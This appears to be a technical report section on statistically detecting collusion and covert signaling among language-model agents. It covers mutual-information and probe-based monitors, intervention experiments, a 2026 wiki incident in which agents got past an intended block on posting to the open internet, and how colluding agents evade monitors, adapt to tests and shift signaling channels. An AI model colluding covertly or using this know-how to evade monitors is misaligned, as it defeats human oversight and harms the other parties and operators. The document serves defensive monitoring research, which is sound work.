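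A common cause can still produce a false result if it reaches the agents at different times. Suppose A reads the supplier page as soon as it changes and B reads it a round later. A's choice then helps predict B's next one, and T(A→B) is 0.029 bits even though A does not influence B. Schreiber notes that the analyst can condition on a known common cause here too. In his recordings of a sleeping patient, more information seemed to flow from heart rate to breathing than the other way, but he warned that both could have been responding to another trigger.

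A longer history needs far more data, as with the entropy tests on delays. Five rounds of B's past give 32 possible histories, with about six rounds of the supplier record for each. The average excess for unrelated agents would be about 0.12 bits, four times the real effect. Schreiber's main simulation used ten runs of 100,000 steps, more than most groups of language-model agents will produce.

*Information Flows?* (2015) argues that transfer entropy doesn't measure information flow, because it can attribute to one source an effect that depends on several. For example, suppose B chooses North exactly when A's and B's last choices differed. If A chooses at random, T(A→B) is a full bit, even though A's choice alone doesn't help predict B's. This is a problem for measuring how many bits A sent, but it matters less to a monitor, because A's choice does affect B's.

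### Information measures in games

In *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) used the mutual information between players' actions to look for players who secretly cooperate against the others. They report that the method detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they extended it to poker.

Rock-paper-scissors is an unusually favorable case because the game itself provides the null model. A player who wants to be unpredictable chooses each option a third of the time, independently of everyone else. In poker, honest players react to the same visible cards and to each other's bets, so the analyst has to account for both. Denamganaï objects that measures of this kind can be high even when no partner acts on a signal, so they may flag innocent exchanges.

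A low mutual information score can also mislead. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) studies learning programs in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. It proves that the programs will never find collusion worthwhile if their actions are entirely uncorrelated. But once two sellers have settled on one fixed high price, their prices no longer vary, so their mutual information is also zero. The analyst therefore needs records from when the prices were still changing.

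Riedl's study tries to distinguish coordination from coincidence in groups of language-model agents. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot exchange messages and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond in the same way, the total keeps swinging past the target, so some agents need to adjust differently from others.

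Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three sets of instructions. The plain version explained the game and recommended always guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona version also gave every agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer. The third version kept the personas and also asked agents to consider what the others might guess.

The study divides the information that two agents' current guesses give about their next ones into four parts:

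total = unique to the first agent + unique to the second + redundancy + synergy

Redundancy is the information available from either guess alone, and synergy is the information available only from both together. Riedl then tested whether synergy was higher in the real records than in shuffled ones. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's total but breaks any lasting roles. The other disrupted the timing, but Riedl describes it in one place as shifting agents relative to each other and in another as moving blocks of rounds for all agents together. The difference matters because moving all agents together preserves any agreement within a round.

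The most important comparison was with simulated agents that search for the target mechanically and never coordinate. Their totals also swing back and forth, so some of the pattern in the real groups could come from ten agents separately following the same feedback. The table gives the probability that the observed synergy would arise by chance after Riedl removed either simple time trends or the mechanical agents' behavior, with guesses sorted into three categories.

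| Instructions | Time trends removed | Mechanical search removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Persona, and consider the others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The two null models give opposite results. Riedl prefers the stricter one and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. That preference is reasonable because the mechanical agents reproduce the obvious innocent explanation. But 0.025 is modest evidence when three sets of instructions were tested and any of them could have passed.

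Another result supports it. Riedl measured how well three agents' guesses jointly predicted the group's next error. After time trends were removed, the joint prediction was clearly above chance only for agents told to consider the others. However, adding a third agent to the best pair barely improved the prediction. Riedl concludes that each agent was aligning with the group's feedback, not forming links with particular partners. The feedback therefore resembles the supplier page, except that the agents' own guesses determine it.

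The agents told to consider the others did not win significantly more often. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) highlights Riedl's finding that neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their combination did. A high synergy score therefore doesn't establish that a group is coordinating effectively, let alone secretly.

These methods are also weak for judging a single group. One of Riedl's measures tests whether the group's error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do. It was significant in only about 3.5 percent of groups, less than the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. The result became highly significant only when Riedl combined hundreds of groups, which a monitor with one suspicious group cannot do.

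### Messages that nobody uses

A real statistical link between a message and an action may not be communication. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signaling, where an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what another agent does.

They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent picks an action and the payoffs change at random every round. Before acting, the agents could send each other messages without a payoff penalty. They seemed to learn to announce their plans. In the smallest games, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for random messages.

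The researchers then trained new agents, replacing every message with a random one before delivery. Receivers could learn nothing from the random messages, yet the original messages still predicted their senders' actions about as well (0.198, compared with 0.202 without scrambling). Without scrambling, changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver's action in 89 percent of the smallest games and 99.9 percent of the largest.

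The link between message and action was an accident of the agents' design, because the same internal layers of each network produced both. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks, the link nearly disappeared in the smallest and largest games. The receivers also had little reason to listen, because the payoffs already gave them most of the information the messages could carry.

Language-model agents could easily produce the same pattern. The same model buys from North and names the file that records the purchase, so A's file names may predict A's purchases even if no other agent reads them. An analyst who finds such a pattern has found a possible sender but still needs to find a receiver.

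Lowe and colleagues recommend intervening to test whether an agent responds to messages. To calculate their measure, the causal influence of communication, they hold the situation fixed, try each possible message and compute how much the receiver's action depends on it. Holding the situation fixed also keeps a response that changes direction between situations from averaging out, as could happen when B agreed with A under one listing and disagreed under the other.

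### Changing what one agent can observe

Suppose the analyst can control what B learns about A. In each of 200 test rounds, a coin flip determines whether B is told that A chose North or South. If B chooses North in 60 of the 100 rounds when it was told "North" and in 40 of the other 100, the table matches the original, and G is again 8.05. This time, neither the supplier page nor a shared model can explain the result, because the coin flip is independent of both. If B had only been following the page, it would have chosen North about equally often in both groups.

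Where the analyst cannot control B's observations so completely, other experiments can exclude particular explanations.

| Experiment | Result if A influences B | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomize the order of options separately for each agent | Agreement continues | A shared preference for the first option | Other shared preferences |
| Delay B's view of A's actions by random amounts | B's reactions move by the same amounts | A shared schedule or shared news | Whether the reaction is ordinary business |
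| Show B actions that A took in other rounds | B stops matching A's real choices | Common causes of the original agreement | Whether A meant to signal |
| Replace A with a fresh copy that has no memory | Agreement falls | Agreement that comes only from the shared model | Whether A's memory held a code or useful facts |
| Give A a random private input | B's choices depend on it | All common causes | Which channel carried it |
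| Isolate the pair from other agents | Agreement continues | A third agent that drives or relays between them | Causes the pair still shares |

Randomizing the order of options takes little effort and doesn't require suspecting a particular agent first. If A and B each pick the first-listed of two suppliers 72.4 percent of the time, shuffling their lists separately lowers their agreement from 60 to 50 percent.

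The replacement for A's real actions should look normal, so an action from another round is better than an empty field. Lowe and colleagues warn against testing a channel by blanking it, because unfamiliar input alone may change a neural network's behavior, even if the messages contained nothing useful. Delaying A's updates creates a similar problem, since a late update may cause timeouts or retries. The analyst can delay an uninvolved agent's updates by the same amounts and check whether B reacts to those as well.

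Language-model agents also vary in their replies to the same prompt. If an agent chooses North half the time, the share of North replies in two sets of ten will differ by about 18 percentage points on average. Denamganaï therefore collects two sets of replies to the unchanged prompt and subtracts the difference between them from the effect of any edit. Another check is whether replays reproduce the agent's original action. In his earlier markets, the most common replayed action matched the logged one in 84 percent of turns.

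Swapping partners can help show where a convention comes from. Denamganaï's rewording test compares the suspected partner with an outsider that runs the same model, and he proposes adding others. One would receive a summary of the pair's past exchanges. If that closed the gap between partner and outsider, the pair's shared history would explain the convention. Another would run a different company's model, and a larger gap with this outsider would suggest that the convention comes from the model itself.

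Giving A a random private input, like the private costs proposed for test auctions, is the most general of these experiments because the analyst doesn't need to know the channel. But the input's effect on B is harder to detect because it reaches B only through A's choices. Suppose A's choice matches its private input 80 percent of the time and B's choice matches A's 60 percent of the time. B then matches the private input in only 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56 percent of rounds. Detecting this as reliably as the 60 percent match between A and B takes about 550 rounds instead of 200. The experiment also misses any signal unrelated to the input, so the analyst should choose an input that A would have a reason to share.

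Once the analyst has used the private input to confirm that information gets through, isolating resources can help find the route. If the pair shares 16 resources and uses only one to signal, the analyst can cut off half of them, check whether the signal stops, and repeat with the half that contains the channel. Four rounds identify the resource.

The experiments need control groups that resemble colluding groups but do not collude. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests monitors on agents that debate and then vote. Its controls include agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel, agents that are told to collude but refuse, and groups under open cost pressure to choose the option that colluders would want. A test that flags these groups is responding to something other than collusion.

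### Agents that adapt to the test

All of these experiments assume that the agents behave the same way in the test as they do otherwise. But B may learn that A's apparent choices have become random and stop following them. This would be sensible for an innocent agent too, but it makes the influence disappear while the analyst is measuring it. Randomizing only a tenth of the rounds reduces the problem, although collecting 200 randomized rounds then takes 2,000 rounds in total. Replaying saved copies of B avoids the problem, because B starts each trial with the same memory.

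Colluding agents may also notice the test and stop signaling until it ends. Denamganaï's method assumes that the agents neither know about the test nor adapt to it. Small random delays and shuffled lists are harder to recognize as a test if they are always part of the environment.

Planting messages can fail to reveal a working channel if the reader checks whether messages are genuine. The agents on OpenAI's message board had begun to sign messages with cryptographic keys, and a reader that trusts only signed messages would ignore anything the analyst planted. The analyst should therefore also try withholding or delaying real messages, which should still change the reader's behavior.

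Cutting off a resource can lead agents to move the signal elsewhere, as when the same agents switched from file contents to folder names within days. If the signal returns after a few rounds, the search by halves will identify the wrong resource. Keeping the random private input running throughout would show that the signal had returned, provided that the agents still share information about that input.

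Agent B could make it look as if an innocent agent A is covertly signaling to it. If B deliberately reacts to meaningless details in A's messages, changing those details will change B's behavior. This result shows only that B responds to the details. To find out whether A is sending anything, the analyst has to vary A's private input and check whether the details change with it.

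## Results of detection tests on language-model agents

An analyst can run such experiments only on agents that the analyst controls. After an incident, the analyst may have only a log and have to rely on statistics alone. In 2026, AI agents left an unusually complete log on a small German wiki that they had turned into a message board. The messages were in plain language, so the agents were clearly communicating, and analysts can use the log to check whether a statistical test would have detected it. Other researchers have tried detectors on simulated teams, where they know which agents they told to collude.

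### The message board on a German wiki

On September 4, 2026, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI models had been writing to the wiki. According to *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026), the collective estimated that the agents had made about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names in roughly six weeks. This incident was separate from the one involving the package store.

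*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes agents that were answering timed research questions. Each agent had to look up a number on a public statistics site, wait 10 to 90 minutes, and then answer a variation of the same question, five or six times in all. An agent on its fourth question could post the first three questions and its answers on a wiki, so that agents on their second question could prepare. OpenAI had meant to stop the agents from writing to the open internet, but the wiki accepted their edits.

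A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on June 2, spent weeks deleting them by hand, and restored the front page at least nine times. Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that researchers had found traces of the agents on several more websites, so this log probably covers only part of what they exchanged.

### A test that could not fail

The collective released 14,591 revisions (saved versions of pages), with their times and authors' names. Murtuza tested whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than expected by chance. The program listed pairs of revisions to the same page within a time window and counted the pairs by different agents. It then shuffled the names among the revisions and counted again.

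A mistake in the program made the first run look like strong evidence of coordination. The program had discarded every pair by a single agent before the test began, so the real count was the highest possible and no shuffle could exceed it. The run produced 2,286,667 pairs, all by different agents, and a probability of about 0.0005 that chance alone would do this. Murtuza noticed the mistake only because the number of cross-agent pairs equaled the total number of pairs.

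A page with four revisions is enough to reproduce the error. Agent A makes the first two and agent B the next two, which gives six pairs of revisions, four of them with one revision from each agent. The table shows what happens if the analyst keeps only those four pairs and then shuffles the agent names.

| Order of authors | Cross-agent pairs among the four kept | Cross-agent pairs among all six |
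|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B (the real order) | 4 | 4 |
| B, B, A, A | 4 | 4 |
| Each of the other four orders | 2 | 4 |

The filtered count averages 2.7 over the six orders, so the real value of 4 looks high. When the analyst keeps all six pairs, every order gives 4, and the test correctly finds no significant result. With millions of pairs, the filtered test will almost always report a significant result. The 0.0005 was 1 in 2,001, the lowest probability that a test with 2,000 shuffles can return.

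Murtuza's corrected program selected the pairs without using the names. It used a 24-hour window and included only agents with at least five edits. It also left out eight busy general pages, such as the front page, which most visitors edit whether or not they are connected. Including those pages would have produced 556,513 pairs instead of 27,162.

In 24,052 of the 27,162 pairs (88.6 percent), the two edits came from different agents. If all 606 agents had been equally active, more than 99 percent of randomly chosen pairs would have come from different agents. The real share was significantly lower than in the shuffled records (p ≈ 0.001), so agents were returning to pages they had just edited more often than chance would predict. This is the opposite of the first result. The direction was the same whether Murtuza included every agent or only those with at least ten edits.

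### Why the timing test missed the messages

Murtuza also searched the text of the posts for ordinary communication words, such as "message", "send" and "reply", but they matched only 33 revisions. The number stayed at 33 after Murtuza added 3,175 more revisions, including those of the front page, where the collective had found many of the messages it quoted. This suggested that the list was missing messages, so Murtuza read a sample of posts and found that the agents used other words. "Relay" appeared in 2,868 revisions, and thousands more referred to numbered rounds or were signed with the agent's name. A new list based on this vocabulary matched 4,320 of 13,692 revisions, or 31.6 percent.

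Nearly a third of the revisions looked like messages to other agents, yet the timing test found less cross-agent activity than chance predicts. Both results can hold because the test counts pairs of edits, so one agent's long session can outweigh many short exchanges. An agent that edits its own page 20 times in a day creates 190 same-agent pairs. If a second agent then adds one message to that page, only 20 of the 210 pairs are cross-agent, far below what chance predicts, even though that message may be the only edit that matters. Ten other pages where one agent asks a question and another answers add only ten pairs. Murtuza found that long sessions by single agents, mostly building large pages of links, dominated the count.

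The statistic also had almost no room to rise. If chance already makes more than 99 percent of pairs cross-agent, coordination can raise it by less than one percentage point, while a few long sessions can lower it by ten points. Murtuza acknowledges that this kind of test has limited power with so many agents.

An agent that found an answer on the wiki and used it had no reason to edit the page, so it left no revision, and the released data do not record what agents read. Even if they did, a 24-hour window would have missed many such exchanges. De Marzo and colleagues found that the typical deleted page had stayed up for about 15 days, long enough to help agents that started long after its author had stopped.

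The vocabulary search is better evidence of communication than the timing test. All 132 matching revisions in a sample contained at least one of the terms that Murtuza considered most reliable, which suggests that few of the matches were accidental. But the sample doesn't show how many messages the list missed or how often it would match posts on an ordinary wiki, and Murtuza built the list from the same posts it was used to count. A match also shows only that an agent wrote something for others, not that anybody read it.

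Murtuza also found that affected pages had on average 0.6 fewer revisions in the week after a deletion than in the week before, with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁰⁷ of this happening by chance. Deletion may not have caused the drop, as Murtuza concludes it did, because most pages would have gone quiet without the moderator. According to De Marzo and colleagues, agents typically wrote on a page for only about an hour. The fair comparison would be with similar pages of the same age that the moderator had not yet deleted.

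Murtuza ends with a checklist for anyone who analyzes such logs. These are its most useful items:

- Choose which pairs to compare before looking at who made them.
- Test for both unusually high and unusually low values, and report which one occurred. A significant result in the uninteresting direction is easy to mistake for coordination.
- Calculate every measure before removing agents with few edits, since an agent that appears once to repost a deleted page may be exactly what the analyst is looking for.
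- Exclude busy general pages only from the counts that they distort. The wiki's front page would have swamped the pair count, but it was also where agents and moderator fought hardest.
- Allow one action to count in several categories. When Murtuza's program gave each revision a single label, the broad category of coordination absorbed the others, and four categories came out at zero.
- Look at examples of matched records as well as the match rate. Two of the files wrote page names differently, so the program at first connected none of 5,217 deletions to a page. After the repair it connected 3,969.

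The last item matters because the mistake produced a zero, which looks like a finding. Murtuza's count of agents that restored deleted pages was also zero at first, because the program was searching for an event name that the data never used. The correct figure was 62 restorations under 53 different names.

### Copied words and names

De Marzo and colleagues used the same log for a different test, which did detect influence between agents. The wiki saved the full text of each page after every edit, so the researchers could compare what an agent wrote with what had been visible just before.

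They chose 17 cases in which agents had two ways of writing the same thing, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round. If ρ is the share of form A among the examples already on the page, their model gives the probability that the next agent will use form A as:

P(A) = μA + (1 − μA − μB) × ρ

Here μA is how often an agent writes form A when the page shows only form B, and μB is how often it writes B when the page shows only A. These two numbers represent the language model's own habits, and the remainder, 1 − μA − μB, represents copying. If μA is 0.05, μB is 0.04 and 80 percent of the examples use form A, the next agent uses A with probability 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 78 percent.

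This separates copying from the most obvious common cause, that all the agents ran similar models. The two habits added up to 0.28 on average for conventions such as capitalization and number formats, where a model has its own defaults, but only 0.09 for names the agents had coined on the wiki. Nearly all uses of those names therefore followed what was already on the page.

Another comparison covered 348 cases in which most examples on the page used one form, but most of the 30 latest uses by other agents elsewhere on the wiki used the other. Agents followed the page in 72 percent of these cases. A preference built into the model would not explain this, because the same preference would apply on every page.

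Agents that wrote on the same page often had the same question, and its wording could have favored one form. This might explain some of the similarity in what they wrote. Comparing two pages about the same question would test this. De Marzo and colleagues also stress that they know only what was visible, not what each agent read.

The agents copied each other's usernames in the same way. If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers also used it. Like the groups in Riedl's guessing game, these agents seem to have responded more to a shared record than to particular partners. Copying a name is harmless in itself, and the result doesn't show that agents used each other's answers. But the test detected influence that the pair count had missed, because it used the content of each edit and what came before it.

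### Detectors that see only behavior

A company that runs a marketplace can record the bids, messages and timing of other companies' agents but can't look inside their models, so its detector has to rely on the agents' behavior.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, measured collusion in teams of agents that were supposed to cooperate. The teams assigned software tickets, arranged hospital transfers or scheduled meetings. In the main experiment, two agents in each team had a private channel as well as the public one, while the same kind of team with only the public channel served as the baseline. Some pairs were not told to collude, and others were told to maximize their own joint reward.

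The first measure is based on regret, here the extra reward that an agent could have earned by changing only its own action. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair:

advantage = mean regret of the others − mean regret of the pair

If the others each missed out on 3 points and the pair each missed out on 1, the pair's advantage is 2. For the second measure, another language model, GPT-5.4, reads the agents' messages and gives a score from 0 to 5.

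Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models.

| Change from the baseline without a private channel | Pair not told to collude | Pair told to favor itself |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 | 15 |
| Models in which the message score rose by at least 1 point | 2 | 15 |

Nakamura and colleagues interpret the first column as a tendency to collude without prompting, mostly hidden from a monitor that reads the messages. The count is weak evidence for that. If a private channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, the advantage would rise for 11 or more of 19 models about 32 percent of the time. For the pairs told to favor themselves, 15 or more would rise only about 1 percent of the time, so the evidence there is much stronger. These counts ignore the size of the rises, and a few large ones could still be meaningful.

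The two measures showed little agreement on which models colluded most. Their correlation across models was −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it, neither distinguishable from zero with 19 models. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but then took ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A monitor would flag these agents if it read only their messages but not if it looked only at their actions.

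Monitoring the team's total performance would not have been enough either. In the hospital setting, when a pair that included the agent controlling shared resources pursued its own reward, the team did about as well as an honest one, while the pair usually did better than its colleagues. Pairs of ordinary departments had fewer useful actions and often failed to benefit. An operator who can't check every agent should therefore start with those that allocate resources.

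The method in *Colosseum* requires knowing in advance which agents form the coalition and how much reward each possible action would have earned. It measures how much a known pair gains, so it has no false-positive rate as an alarm would. Nakamura and colleagues also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of giving two agents an extra way to talk. A second public channel of the same size would be a useful control.

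*Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) is designed to flag hidden signals in agents' text by combining several tests over repeated runs with the same groups. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* describes this combination as a sequential test, in which evidence accumulates from one run to the next. Ghanem (2026) points out that the environments in *Audit the Whisper* have no tools and that the colluding agents can adapt only within a fixed family of codes. The results therefore offer little guidance on detecting agents that could signal through files or tool calls.

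Ghanem's own design, in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, covers those routes. It would combine five kinds of evidence:

- mutual information between an agent's output and an outcome, such as who wins an auction, over many runs
- a permutation test that shuffles the agents' identities
- unusual wording compared with normal text for the same situation
- regular or otherwise odd timing
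- unusual sequences of tool calls and their settings

The permutation part measures how many standard deviations the real value lies from the average of the shuffled ones. If the real pairing of agents and outcomes scores 12, and the shuffled pairings average 8 with a standard deviation of 2, the result is (12 − 8)/2 = 2. A trained model would then combine all the evidence into one score. To set the alarm threshold, the analyst would run groups known to be innocent and choose the score that only 1 percent, or 0.1 percent, of them exceed.

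Combining the signals makes sense because agents that hide a code in one place may still leave traces in another. The permutation test assumes that agents are interchangeable when they aren't colluding. But a supplier with a warehouse near the customer should win more often than its rivals even without collusion, and shuffling identities would make those wins look suspicious. The analyst would have to shuffle only among agents with similar costs, as with the wholesale prices in the kettle example. Ghanem labels the paper's results as placeholders, so the detector has no measured detection rate yet.

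### Reading the models' activations

An operator that runs its own agents can also use a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognize something, such as deception, from a language model's activations. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes text. A probe could reveal collusion that the agents never mention.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for detecting collusion between agents. Its training tasks put four agents on a committee that votes between two options. In half of the 100 runs, some of the agents talk privately beforehand and are told to secretly steer the vote toward the worse option.

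The probe scores each of the four agents, and the monitor has to combine the scores into one decision. One method uses the highest score. Another, Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. With scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the first method gives 3.0 and the second gives 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5. If only one agent scores high, say 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the first method still gives 3.0, but the second falls to 1.5. Deception Split therefore suits pairs of colluders, and the highest score suits groups in which only one agent's score reveals the collusion. Rose and colleagues found that no method was best on every model and task.

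Rose and colleagues report most results as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen collusive run above a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On new committee tasks, probes reached 1.00 for all four models tested. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to two kinds of unfamiliar task.

In the first test, two of four blackjack players cooperated by passing information about the cards through ordinary table talk. The best detection method for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read the conversation, did much worse, catching only 11 of the 20 collusive runs even with examples from the probes' training data.

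The second group of tasks included sabotaging a code review, manipulating a share price and slanting news coverage. The probes scored well above chance on these tasks, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best method for one of the models, Llama-3.1-70B, caught only 38 percent of the collusive runs. At the same false-positive rate, the best method for the blackjack task caught all of the collusive runs.

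These 1 percent figures are less precise than they look because there were only 20 innocent runs for blackjack and 36 for the other tasks. With so few runs, "1 percent" meant a threshold that no innocent run exceeded, and the true false-positive rate could be as high as 14 percent for blackjack and 8 percent for the other tasks.

Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on agents that nobody had told to collude. Two agents check each other's work and decide whether to accept it, but a software bug prevents them from sending enough of it for a proper check. At least one agent accepted the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds, and Rose and colleagues counted those rounds as collusive. The agents mentioned the collusion in their written explanations in only two of the 229.

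Three of the five ways of combining the probe's output were no better than guessing here, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. Collusion without instructions may look different inside the model. Alternatively, many of the 229 episodes may not have been collusion at all, because an agent that approves work it can't verify may just be careless. Rose and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility. It would also make the figure of 2 in 229 less striking, since careless agents would have had no plan to mention.

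*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) examines an even less readable kind of communication, in which agents in simulated auctions pass their internal states directly to each other instead of writing messages. Its monitor detects unusual states and estimates how much each one changes the receiver's bids. The AUROC was 0.993 when all the agents ran the same model and 0.854 when they ran different ones. It stayed at or above 0.917 with up to 100 bidders. Checking every planned exchange within the cartel took at most 0.2 percent of the effort of checking all possible sender–receiver pairs, or about 20 of 9,900. That saving would presumably disappear if the bidders to check were not known in advance.

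Agents that know about a monitor or try to avoid its attention can often go undetected. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found this for monitors that read messages. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports the same for activation probes with a fixed threshold.

### Instructions mistaken for decisions

In NARCBench's committee tasks, every colluding agent had read an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, without detecting whether the agent intended to follow it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tested this in November 2026 with 2,500 committee discussions, including some in which agents received the instruction and refused to collude.

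| What the test compares | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe built by the NARCBench method: colluders and refusers | 0.46 |
| New probe that learned to treat refusers as innocent: colluders and refusers | 1.00 |
| The same new probe, after removing the instruction from the agents' input | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents that freely chose whether to collude, also without the instruction | 0.73 |

The NARCBench method could not tell colluders from refusers at all. AcMAS, another published detector, flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88 percent of the colluders but also 85 percent of the refusers. The new probe separated the two groups perfectly, but mostly because the refusers' input contained a note saying that they had declined. Without that note and the instruction, the probe's score fell to near chance.

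The last row is the best evidence that activations contain information about the decision itself. All of these agents had read the same instruction, so the probe could not use it to tell them apart. As a detector, though, the probe caught only 45 percent of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

The study found two other ways to make a detector look better than it is. One is to score each committee after the vote, when the outcome is already in the record. When Rose and colleagues did this, a simple rule that checks for votes for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 without access to the models, but the rule detects nothing before the vote. A warning after the decision may still help an investigation, but it can't prevent the harm.

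The other problem is that a probe may beat monitors that read text without being especially good, since the conversation often contained nothing for those monitors to find. In 57 percent of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. A monitor that knew every agent's public position in each round caught only 5 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

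In a final experiment, the researchers used additional training instead of instructions to give agents the goal of colluding. The probes distinguished these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, even in messages sent before any of them had said anything suspicious in public. The researchers had registered this test in advance, so they could not have chosen a favorable analysis afterwards. The result is encouraging for detecting hidden goals that no prompt reveals, but the probes may have detected some other effect of the additional training. Testing them on honest agents given an equal amount of similar training, with a harmless shared goal, would help determine whether they did.

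## Setting alarm thresholds and knowing what tests will miss

Even when a detector has an AUROC of 0.995, the operator must choose the score that triggers an alarm. If signaling is rare, most alarms can be false, as with the screens for rigged tenders.

### One real alarm in six

Suppose an operator runs 200 agents and tests every pair for signaling. There are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, and five of them are signaling. The test has 80 percent power and a false-positive rate of 0.001.

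The test flags about 4 of the 5 signaling pairs and about 20 of the 19,895 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. That is still useful, because a pair chosen at random has only a 1 in 3,980 chance of signaling. But the operator would get about 20 alarms even if no pairs were signaling, so the total number of alarms is weak evidence of whether any are.

Testing fewer pairs reduces false alarms. If the matrix of shared resources rules out all but 2,000 pairs, and the five are among those left, the number of false alarms falls to about 2. The operator has to rule out pairs before looking at their scores.

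The operator can also follow up each alarm with an experiment on fresh data. An experiment with 80 percent power and a false-positive rate of 1 percent would confirm about 3.2 of the 4 real alarms and 0.2 of the 20 false ones. Nearly all the confirmed cases would be real, although the two steps together would catch only 64 percent of signaling pairs.

### Correcting for many tests

A p-value is the probability that an innocent pair would score at least as high as the pair in question. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5 percent chance across 19,900 pairs, the cutoff for each pair is 0.05 / 19,900, or about 0.0000025.

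The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false-discovery rate, which is the average share of alarms that are false. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth one with k × q / 19,900, where q is the acceptable share. If q is 10 percent, the cutoffs are 0.000005, 0.000010, 0.000015 and so on. The analyst finds the last p-value at or below its cutoff and flags that pair and all those before it. Suppose the smallest p-values are 0.000001, 0.000007 and 0.000014, and all later ones miss their cutoffs. The procedure flags three pairs, while Bonferroni flags only one.

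The table shows roughly what each rule would do in the example if the test scores follow a bell curve.

| Rule | Typical cutoff | Signaling pairs flagged, of 5 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.001 | 4.0 | 20 |
| False-discovery rate of 50 percent | 0.00016 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| False-discovery rate of 10 percent | 0.00001 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Bonferroni | 0.0000025 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

With a Bonferroni correction, the analyst would need about 1.9 times as much data per pair to regain 80 percent power. Permutation tests also need far more shuffles, about 398,000 to reach the Bonferroni cutoff. The analyst can save time by running a short test on every pair and adding shuffles only for those that look suspicious.

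Each agent belongs to 199 pairs, so one innocent agent with unusual habits can cause many false alarms at once. The Bonferroni correction remains valid despite this dependence between tests. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers only independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence.

### Testing a live stream

Monitoring a live system also raises the false alarm rate if an analyst retests a pair as data accumulate and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. The chance of flagging an innocent pair is about 19 percent with ten evenly spaced tests and about 25 percent with 20. An analyst who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually flag every innocent pair.

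A sequential test allows for this. Suppose the two agents that choose between suppliers North and South agree in 50 percent of rounds if innocent and 60 percent if signaling. The analyst starts with an evidence score of 1, then multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after each agreement and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after each disagreement.

For an innocent pair, the two multipliers are equally likely, so the average score stays at 1, like the average money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so an alarm threshold of 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5 percent, no matter how often the analyst checks the score.

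If the pair is signaling, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 per round, so the score takes about 150 rounds to reach 20. Correcting for all 19,900 pairs raises the threshold to 398,000, which the score takes about 640 rounds to reach.

This version works poorly if agents start signaling late. After 1,000 innocent rounds, the score is typically around one billionth, and the pair would have to signal for about another 1,000 rounds to bring it back to 1. A change-point test solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This test will eventually raise false alarms, but a threshold of 1,000 keeps them at least 1,000 rounds apart on average.

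*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* suggests sequential tests for agents that spread a signal over several sessions. A monitor that resets each session discards weak evidence that could add up. Carrying that evidence forward requires agent identities that stay the same between sessions.

### Calibrating on innocent runs

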